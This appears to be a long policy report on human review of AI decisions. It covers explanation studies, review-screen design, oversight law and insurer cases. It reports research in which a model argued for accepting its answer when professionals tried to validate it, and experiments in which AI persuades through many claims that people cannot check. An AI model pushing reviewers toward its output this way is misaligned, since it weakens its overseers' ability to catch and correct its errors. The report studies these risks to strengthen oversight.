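
A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared how lay people and primary care physicians judged images of skin lesions. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI predictions lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when shown alone and by 21.1% when shown with a written explanation. When the AI was right, predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than predictions alone did. Explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

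Physicians were better at resisting bad explanations. They improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with predictions alone, though the difference could be due to chance. With explanations, their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

Explained predictions can raise a weak reviewer's average accuracy while making her worse at catching the system's errors. Suppose the lay figures are percentage points and would stay the same with a system that is right 90% of the time. Explained predictions would then raise lay people's accuracy by about 10 points overall (90% of 13.4, minus 10% of 21.1). But an agency can use the system's correct answers without a reviewer. It needs her to catch the 10% that are wrong, and on those the explained predictions would lower her accuracy by 21.1 points.

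The best result for explanations comes from a study of specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, helped much less. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63–80% of the time.

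Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, but this excluded many informative cases. Radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the plain output (25–31%). The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasoning can help specialists than that it helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

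These radiologists had nearly 14 years of experience on average and could compare each step with the scan. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help if they let a person verify the answer, and that most don't. Spatola cites Stanford researchers who similarly concluded that explanations reduce over-reliance if using them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. Someone trying to spot fake hotel reviews can't do much with a list of the words a classifier weighted most heavily, because she can't check whether those words indicate a fake.

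Many experts would still object to hiding the system's reasoning. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, 77% of an international panel rejected the claim that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. One panellist, Yan Chow, said that without explanations, disagreements come down to human intuition against an algorithmic black box.

The caseworker can't object that the £3,100 was arrears unless she knows that the system counted it as income. To know that, she needs to see the inputs and the rule, not three paragraphs on why the refusal is reasonable. The agency can keep the full explanation for appeals and for the people who maintain the system, and let her open it after she has recorded her answers.

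### What the persuasion experiments imply

Long rationales are also risky because current AI systems are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a UK policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much in charitable donations as professional canvassers.

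The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

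These people were giving opinions on policy rather than reviewing decisions, so they had no case file to check and no responsibility for the outcome. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, whereas an agency would normally instruct its system to decide a claim. Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though that wouldn't help a caseworker who accepts a refusal the same day.

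The experiments suggest that a caseworker can't reliably tell which claims in a fluent rationale are false, though they don't show that an AI would talk her out of a correct objection. The agency should therefore show her only as many claims as she has time to check. At 30 seconds each, 37 claims would take more than 18 minutes, while four would take two minutes, half of her time for the file.

The agency should also be cautious about adding a chat box where the caseworker can question the system. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model responded with arguments for accepting its answer. If the caseworker objects to a decision, she can send the claim back for reconsideration and get a new decision without arguing with the system.

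### What a non-expert can check

A caseworker who can't tell whether the refusal is right can still read the employer's letter and see that it dates the payment to an earlier year. The system should therefore show its statement about the letter beside the passage it relies on, so she doesn't have to search a twelve-page scan.

She can check the input data in the same way. The screen should show the £3,100, the month, the source of the record and the name on it, because she may spot that the record belongs to the claimant's brother. The system should cite the rule it applied and the dates when that rule was in force. She doesn't need legal training to notice that an income limit expired in April.

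The screen should also prompt the reviewer directly for information that she has and the system lacks, such as what the claimant told her on the phone, because a page full of documents can make it seem that everything relevant is already there.

Links to sources help the reviewer check the documents the system used, but they don't show what it left out. A decision can quote three documents accurately and omit a fourth. The screen should list every document the agency holds on the claim and mark those the system did not use.

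Suppose 6 of the system's 10 errors on the hundred claims come from a wrong or missing fact, and the caseworker catches 80% of them. She also mistakenly changes a correct fact on 2 of the 90 claims the system got right, reversing both decisions. She corrects 4.8 errors and introduces 2, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%. She would lower accuracy only if she spoiled 5 or more of the 90. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone who is right about only 70% of whole claims can improve a system that is right about 90%.

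### Choosing which facts to ask about

Four minutes isn't long enough to check every fact in a file, so the agency has to choose. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts of a case to send to a person when an AI has already assessed all of them. In a simple version of their model, the value of asking about one factor is

β² × Var(h),

where h is the part of the person's judgement on that factor that nobody could have predicted from the AI's assessments. Var(h) measures how much this part varies from case to case, and β measures how strongly it predicts the right outcome. A question is worth asking only if both are reasonably large. With invented numbers for the benefits claim:

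| Question for the caseworker | β | Var(h) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the March payment regular income? | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.072 |
| Has the system added up the income correctly? | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Does the claimant seem honest? | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |

The sum is important, but the system almost always gets it right, so her answer adds little. Her impressions of honesty vary a lot but predict almost nothing.

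Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects. A statistical model using only GPT-5-mini's assessments of those aspects predicted a paper's average score with a typical error of about 0.70 on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects cut the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten. Two other AI models gave similar results.

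The method selected the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was, and how significant it was. An agency may likewise find that a short, fixed list of questions works as well as one tailored to each claim.

Sending people the aspects on which they were likely to disagree most with the AI worked much less well. If an AI always scores two points too high, the disagreement is large, but subtracting two points corrects the scores without asking anyone.

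The test used old reviews, from which a language model extracted the human judgements. No reviewer worked this way, and Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, because a reviewer still has to read the whole paper. They also treat human judgement as the standard, since they predict the reviewers' average score. A benefits agency whose system is better than its reviewers can't do that. It should estimate β against the results of fully investigated claims, which would show whether the caseworker's answers help or just add noise.

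The method can also leave out an important factor because it is rare. It never selected ethics, which only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues recommend protecting such factors, so that a person always assesses them. Protecting ethics added one question and barely changed the error. The benefits agency's protected factors should include hardship, because its caseworkers have a mandate to consider it even if it rarely changes a decision.

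Nobody checks the AI's work on the factors the method leaves out, and the AI may make the same mistake on thousands of files. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend full human review of a random sample. They also advise asking the reviewer for a judgement before showing the AI's rationale, because the rationale can anchor that judgement.

### Critiques and debates

The agency could also have a second AI look for faults in each decision and show the caseworker what it finds. AI safety researchers have proposed having two AIs debate and letting a person who knows less than either choose the winner. The researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

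A critic that always produces an objection can make decisions much less accurate. Suppose it raises a sound objection to 6 of the system's 10 wrong decisions and a plausible but mistaken one to 15 of the 90 right ones. A caseworker who accepts every objection lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%. If she checks them, accepting 90% of the sound ones and rejecting 80% of the mistaken ones, accuracy rises to 92.4%. The critique should therefore point to something she can check, such as the line in the employer's letter that gives the dates, rather than just state that "the income assessment may be unreliable."

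Suppose two AIs debate only the 34 claims on which the reviewer would reject the system's decision, and she picks a side in each debate. To improve on the system, she has to be right more than 79% of the time, as would a colleague who confirms her rejections. Without the debates she is right on only 21% of those claims, so the debates would have to change her mind in most of the cases where she was wrong.

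The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that it would, since participants hardly noticed which claims were false. But the persuader had no opponent to point out the falsehoods, which is what a debate is supposed to add. The results are therefore a stronger warning about one-sided critiques than about debates. They also suggest giving both sides the same small number of claims, so that neither wins by making more of them.

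Showing alternatives to the system's answer isn't enough. With Spitzer and colleagues' list of five diagnoses, radiologists saw four alternatives to the first, yet they followed wrong first suggestions far more often than with the plain output. Having the same model analyze a case further may not help either. In the study of rare blood diseases, further analysis did not make up for the models' biased output. An agency that wants to use critiques or debates should first test them on its own reviewers, with claims whose correct result it already knows.

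### A review screen for the benefits claim

The caseworker works down this page from the top. The system's decision stays hidden until she has answered the questions.

| What the screen shows | Why |
|---|---|
| The claimant's file, with a list of every document the agency holds | Wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most in the study by Dratsch and colleagues |
| Three questions of fact, such as "Was the £3,100 regular income?" | Human judgements on three of ten aspects predicted scores as well as all ten in the data of Tan and colleagues |
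| A question that always appears: "Do you know of any hardship or other fact that the file leaves out?" | An automatic choice of questions can miss rare factors, and only she may have this information |
| The system's decision, in at most four statements, each beside the passage, figure or dated rule it relies on, with unused documents marked | Lane and colleagues found that rationales raised compliance without improving decisions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that more claims persuaded people more, accurate or not |
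| The award recalculated from her answers, next to the original | Trainee radiologists classified images correctly and still followed the AI's wrong estimate |
| At most one objection from a second AI, linked to a document | Arithmetic only: it helps if she can check the objection, so the agency should test it before using it |
| Three choices that take equal effort: accept the decision, correct an input, or send it back with an objection. Each asks her to name the document that settled the matter | If accepting is quicker, she has a reason to accept. There is no chat box, because a model may argue for its answer |
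| A link to the full explanation, which opens after she has answered the questions | The panel in MIT Sloan Management Review wanted explanations kept, and opening them later limits their influence on her answers |

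## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The review screen doesn't let the caseworker grant the claim herself, but the law may require that she have the power to do so. In the EU, people who oversee the riskier kinds of AI system must be able to override them, and several other laws have a similar effect. These laws mostly cover the reviewer's power and competence, with very little about whether her overrides improve the decisions.

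### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the housing claims, the software vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

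- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires the provider to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but nobody has to show that reviewers resist it. The article also doesn't mention the opposite tendency, to rely too little on the system. That tendency was stronger in Berger and colleagues' datasets, and a warning about over-reliance could make it worse.

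Article 26 sets out the agency's main duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, tell claimants that the agency is using AI, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs would supply some of the data for measuring overrides, but six months may be too short to find out how a refused family fared.

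Article 26 doesn't define "necessary competence", but the abilities listed in Article 14 suggest that it means being able to understand and control the system. Legislators presumably didn't intend to require reviewers to be at least as good at the task as the system, because then nobody could lawfully oversee a system that outperforms every available person. The EDPS argues that effective oversight sometimes requires expertise in the field, such as radiology for someone who checks a system that reads scans. A caseworker who knows the housing rules well could meet that standard and still be less accurate than the software.

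The Act regulates the accuracy of the AI system but sets no matching requirement for the accuracy of decisions after a person has reviewed them. Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance and accuracy.

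### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An agency that started using its housing system in 2026 and doesn't change the design therefore has nearly four years to comply.

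The delay was partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying a group of articles that includes 14 and 26. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the draft guidelines released around the same time as the Omnibus instead cover transparency and which systems count as high-risk.

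The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations that use any AI previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still includes the stricter duty in Article 26, so an agency must still train the people who oversee a high-risk system.

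### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Under this rule, a single refusal to confirm blocks the match, which is nearly the reverse of reject-then-confirm. A deployer that required a colleague's approval before a checker could reject a match would break the rule.

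To see what the second person adds, suppose the system flags 100 people, 80 of them correctly, and each checker independently confirms 90% of the correct matches and 30% of the wrong ones.

| People who must confirm | Correct matches acted on | Wrong matches acted on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| One | 72 | 6 |
| Two | 64.8 | 1.8 |

The second checker prevents 4.2 wrongful identifications but loses 7.2 correct ones, so the rule makes sense if acting on a wrong match is more than about 1.7 times as bad as missing a right one. The benefit depends on the checkers' errors being independent. The word "separately" suggests that the checks should be independent, but the article doesn't expressly forbid the second checker from knowing what the first one decided.

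The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match in these areas can do great damage. Article 26 adds a weaker protection. Police who use such systems to identify someone after the event may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

### Decisions "based solely" on automation

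Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

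An organisation can escape these restrictions by putting a person into the process, which gives it an incentive to choose someone who won't slow things down. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018. They said that oversight should be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

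Courts have also considered whether human involvement was more than a formality. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, but the court treated their involvement as little more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA only supplied the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that supplies an agency with eligibility scores might be making the decision, even if an agency employee signs the letter to the claimant.

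These rulings are hard to apply when the system is better than the reviewer. A caseworker who has learned that she is usually wrong when she disagrees should follow the system nearly all the time, and an observer may be unable to tell her from someone who never opens the file. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show whether the officers were reviewing cases properly. In the example of the hundred claims, an excellent reviewer who caught 6 of the system's 10 errors and never overturned a good decision would agree with it 94% of the time.

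An agency in this position can accept that its decisions are automated, get a law that authorises them, and offer human review to anyone who asks. This is more honest than pretending that its caseworkers decide. It resembles the review on appeal that Cohen and colleagues proposed, and it has the same weakness, because the people with the best cases may not ask.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The Act permits solely automated decisions more widely than EU law does, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. But organisations must tell people about significant decisions made this way, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and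 contest the result.

The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. That could matter for the Home Office's immigration tool, IPIC, because if an official accepts a recommendation without recording a reason, it is hard to prove that her involvement in that case was meaningful.

### Firing and medical claims in the United States

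California has rules on automated decisions in general and a newer law on dismissals. The general rules come from the state's privacy agency and apply to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. A business is exempt if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An agency could turn this test into a checklist more easily than it could "meaningful human involvement".

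In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version of the law on dismissals, calling it too restrictive and arguing that the privacy rules would already cover part of the problem (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", which is Chapter 859 of the state's 2026 statutes (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

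Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire somebody. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that if the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If she can't, or if she finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, which, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, has to disclose that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output.

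Both articles give 1 July 2027 as the starting date. A third, National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), gives 1 January 2027, so an employer should check the statute. The third article also gives an example in which software reports chronic absenteeism from an employee's timecards, but her file shows that she was on protected leave. The reviewer can catch this error by finding the leave record, without being better than the software at analysing timecards.

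In effect, SB 947 lets the reviewer stop the employer from using the system's output against somebody, but it doesn't ask her to check the people whom the system left alone. If the system recommends 100 dismissals, and it and the reviewer are as accurate as they were with the hundred claims, she would cut the wrongful dismissals from 10 to 3 but also block 27 justified ones. Her review is worthwhile if a wrongful dismissal is more than about four times as bad as blocking a justified one. The employer can still act on other evidence, so some of the 27 would probably go ahead anyway.

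The law does less to stop a reviewer who corroborates every result. All 10 wrongful dismissals would go through, and each employee would get a notice saying a person had backed up the result. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version described it as requiring "independent corroboration". The enacted law lets the reviewer use the same data the system used, which won't help if the data are wrong. It also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so an employer might avoid the duty by claiming that the software was only one factor.

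Health care has similar rules. Arizona's HB 2175, signed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial of a claim as not medically necessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Like SB 947, the law protects people only from unfavourable decisions. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

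### What each law demands

| Law | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Reasons from the reviewer | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To override the output or stop the system | "Necessary" competence and training | The system's limits and how to read its output | Not stated, though reviewers must have "necessary support" | Not stated | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
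| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | To change the decision | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | Implied | Implied | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| California privacy rules | To change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Not stated | Not stated | No |
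| California SB 947 | To block the use of the output | Not stated | The underlying data or other supporting evidence | Not stated | Not stated, but a notice must disclose that a person corroborated the output | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | To refuse to approve a denial | Must be a medical director | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No |

The column on time is the most worrying. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. The EDPS recounts that staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them, so they would have satisfied the authority column. But it says management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

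### Whether anyone has to prove that overrides help

None of the laws in the table expressly requires evidence that overrides improve decisions. Their supporters have mostly argued that humans should control AI. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, said in a California Senate press release, "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around."

The AI Act arguably requires such evidence indirectly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the purpose of that oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a caseworker's overrides cause more wrongful refusals than they correct, it is hard to call her oversight effective. But the article describes what reviewers must be able to do, not what they must achieve, and the oversight only has to "aim" to reduce the risks. As the text stands, a regulator could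 easily fault an agency whose caseworkers had no power to override, but would find it much harder to fault one whose caseworkers used that power badly.

The 2025 EDPS briefing sets a higher standard. It calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that definition, most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did not provide meaningful oversight, although they had all the authority that any of these laws could require.

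Much of the briefing lists assumptions that the EDPS considers false, including that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The EDPS illustrates the second with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in a number of cases. IBM relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

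The briefing adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to intervene, enough information, real freedom to act, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions still concern the reviewer rather than her results. To measure results, the EDPS calls for standard metrics of oversight performance. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for organisations to publish test results for their human oversight. The briefing expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an agency wouldn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

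The closest thing to a legal duty is the rule that banks must analyse the results of each person's overrides, but it doesn't require them to act on a poor record.

Lawmakers may have good reasons for not demanding proof that reviewers improve decisions. A small council couldn't easily run a trial with 740 cases for each reviewer, and might drop human review altogether if the law required one. Someone who loses her job may also be entitled to a person's attention, whether or not it improves the average decision. Neither reason applies very well to a national agency that already keeps the logs and makes thousands of decisions a month.

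### Whether sending a decision back is enough

An agency might want to let its caseworkers reject the system's decision and have it decide again, with the second decision final. In the running example, this raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but it is doubtful whether the AI Act allows it.

The argument for limiting a reviewer's power to override rests first on the wording of the law. Article 14 joins several powers with "or", so one may be enough, and a caseworker who sends back a refusal is using the power to disregard an output. She needs these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and withholding a power that would do more harm than good is arguably proportionate. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

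The argument against this is that the second answer is also an output. If the system refuses the claim again and the caseworker can do nothing about it, she can't disregard, override or reverse the output in that particular situation. The power to ask for another decision is much smaller than the power to overturn one. This seems the stronger reading, and an agency would be unwise to rely on the other before the Commission's guidelines or a court has settled the matter.

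The other laws support the same conclusion. A claimant entitled to human intervention under the GDPR hasn't really received it if the person she reaches can only rerun the software. The UK test depends on human involvement in taking the decision, and a caseworker who objected and was overruled has a weak claim to have taken it. SB 947 would require a person to corroborate the second output just like the first, so an employer couldn't let a repeated recommendation override the reviewer's objection.

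The agency can fix this without giving every caseworker unrestricted power to overturn decisions. Article 14 refers to the "natural persons" assigned to oversight, in the plural, and does not require each of them to hold every power. The agency could let the caseworker refer a repeated refusal to a senior official who can overturn it. Routine review of repeated decisions can lower accuracy, so although the official should be able to overturn any of them, they should normally do so only when the caseworker can point to a fact the system did not have.

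At the earlier reversal rates, about 5 of her 8 objections of that kind would come back unchanged. An official who judges 90% of those correctly would raise accuracy from 91.5% to about 93%.

Article 14 seems to forbid a cap on overrides that leaves nobody able to overturn a refusal once the caseworker has used up her allowance. A cap on the overrides she can make alone is easier to defend, provided that an official with the power to decide looks at further cases once she reaches it.

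## Testing whether the override is a real check

An agency can give an official full power to overturn refusals and still have nobody checking them. The official may sign every refusal without reviewing it, or managers may overrule every objection. Journalists have reported problems of both kinds at American health insurers. Both disputes are still in court, and neither court has decided whether the main allegations are true.

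### Cigna's bulk denials

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checks each test on a bill against a list of conditions that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. If they don't match, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

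Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In its formal answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* that Cigna couldn't meet this promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But at that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors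 worked. Cigna also produced evidence that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through the algorithm, PxDx, and the court dismissed their complaints about it.

Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by both sides, gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date.

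### naviHealth's target for nursing-home stays

UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home. It compares the patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients. A case manager then recommends either more care or an end to payment, and one of naviHealth's physicians decides.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health-news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Former employees said that anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

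UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. According to the company, medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1% target relied on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and didn't apply to any individual patient's care.

Patients' families sued, and their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its March *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but required UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until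 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August, the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence about premiums (*Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

Neither case is evidence about reviewers who know less than the system. Cigna's doctors may well have done better than a list of matching codes if they had opened the files. But a benefits agency could fail in the same ways, and no single measure would reveal both failures. Measuring review time would detect sign-offs of 1.2 seconds, but it would miss the problem at naviHealth, where a case manager could spend an hour on a file and recommend more care, and a physician could still reject her recommendation.

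### Override rate

The override rate, the share of decisions a reviewer rejects, is the easiest number to collect, but it shows very little by itself. The caseworker reviewing the hundred claims rejects 34 of them. Someone who picked 34 files without reading them would have the same override rate, but only about 3 of those files would contain errors, so precision would be 10% instead of 21%.

| | The caseworker | Rejects 34 at random | Accepts everything |
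|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| Override precision | 21% | 10% | None to measure |
| Rejects, out of 50 known errors | 35 | 17 | 0 |
| Rejects, out of 50 known right decisions | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Final accuracy, if rejections replace the system's answer | 70% | 63% | 90% |

A reviewer who accepts every AI decision produces the most accurate results but checks nothing. An agency therefore needs to know both whether its reviewers are checking and whether their checking helps. A trial before launch can show whether checking helps, but that result may not last, because reviewers may stop reading the files once the trial is over.

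A near-zero override rate is more suspicious when the system is often wrong. If the system gets 10% of claims wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, the chance that she will find nothing to reject in 50 files is less than 3%. If the system gets only 1% wrong, that chance is about 70%.

People who approve a long run of correct decisions tend to stop looking at them, a problem often called approval fatigue. It also affects people who supervise AI agents that ask for permission before each action. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful, a harmful request arrives about once every two working weeks. The supervisor should approve the other 99.9%, which is almost indistinguishable from approving them all.

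The override rate can help detect fatigue if software assigns files at random. A caseworker who overrides the system on 34% of her files in the morning and 10% in the late afternoon is probably getting tired, because the files are similar on average. Sending her fewer files, chosen from the types where her overrides improve decisions, would do more good than reminding her to concentrate.

### Review time

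A short enough review time can prove that nobody read a file. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At the benefits caseworker's four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for nearly 60 doctors. ProPublica also reports that one Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even working full-time on nothing else, that doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim.

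The agency can estimate the minimum time a review takes by timing its most careful caseworkers on the shortest files. If none of them can read the employer's letter and compare it with the system's figures in under 50 seconds, an approval after 20 seconds wasn't a review. An approval after two minutes might not have been one either, because the software records how long the file was open, not whether anyone was reading it. If the agency disables the approval button for the first 50 seconds, it will mostly teach caseworkers to open a file and look at something else.

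An average review time can hide rushed approvals. A reviewer who approves 90 files after ten seconds each and leaves another 10 open for 38 minutes each averages about four minutes per file. The agency should look at the share of files reviewed for less than the minimum time, and it should record a separate time for each file so that a batch of 50 approvals isn't counted as 50 reviews.

### Seeded errors

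A more direct test is to put known errors in the queue and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a weapon to some X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener flags it, and then tells the screener it wasn't real.

A benefits agency can build its seeded errors from closed claims that somebody has fully investigated. The best seeded errors repeat mistakes the system has made. Otherwise, the agency can change an input as happens in practice, for example by entering arrears as regular income, applying last year's limit or removing the landlord's letter. It should then run the system on the altered file, so that the refusal and its supporting statements look like those in any other case. It should also change names and dates, since reviewers would easily spot a claim from two years ago.

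*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) gives an example that would make a good model. Debby Day, a doctor at Cigna, noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. The error would almost certainly have led to a denial if Day hadn't corrected it. A reviewer could catch such an error without knowing more about epilepsy than the system.

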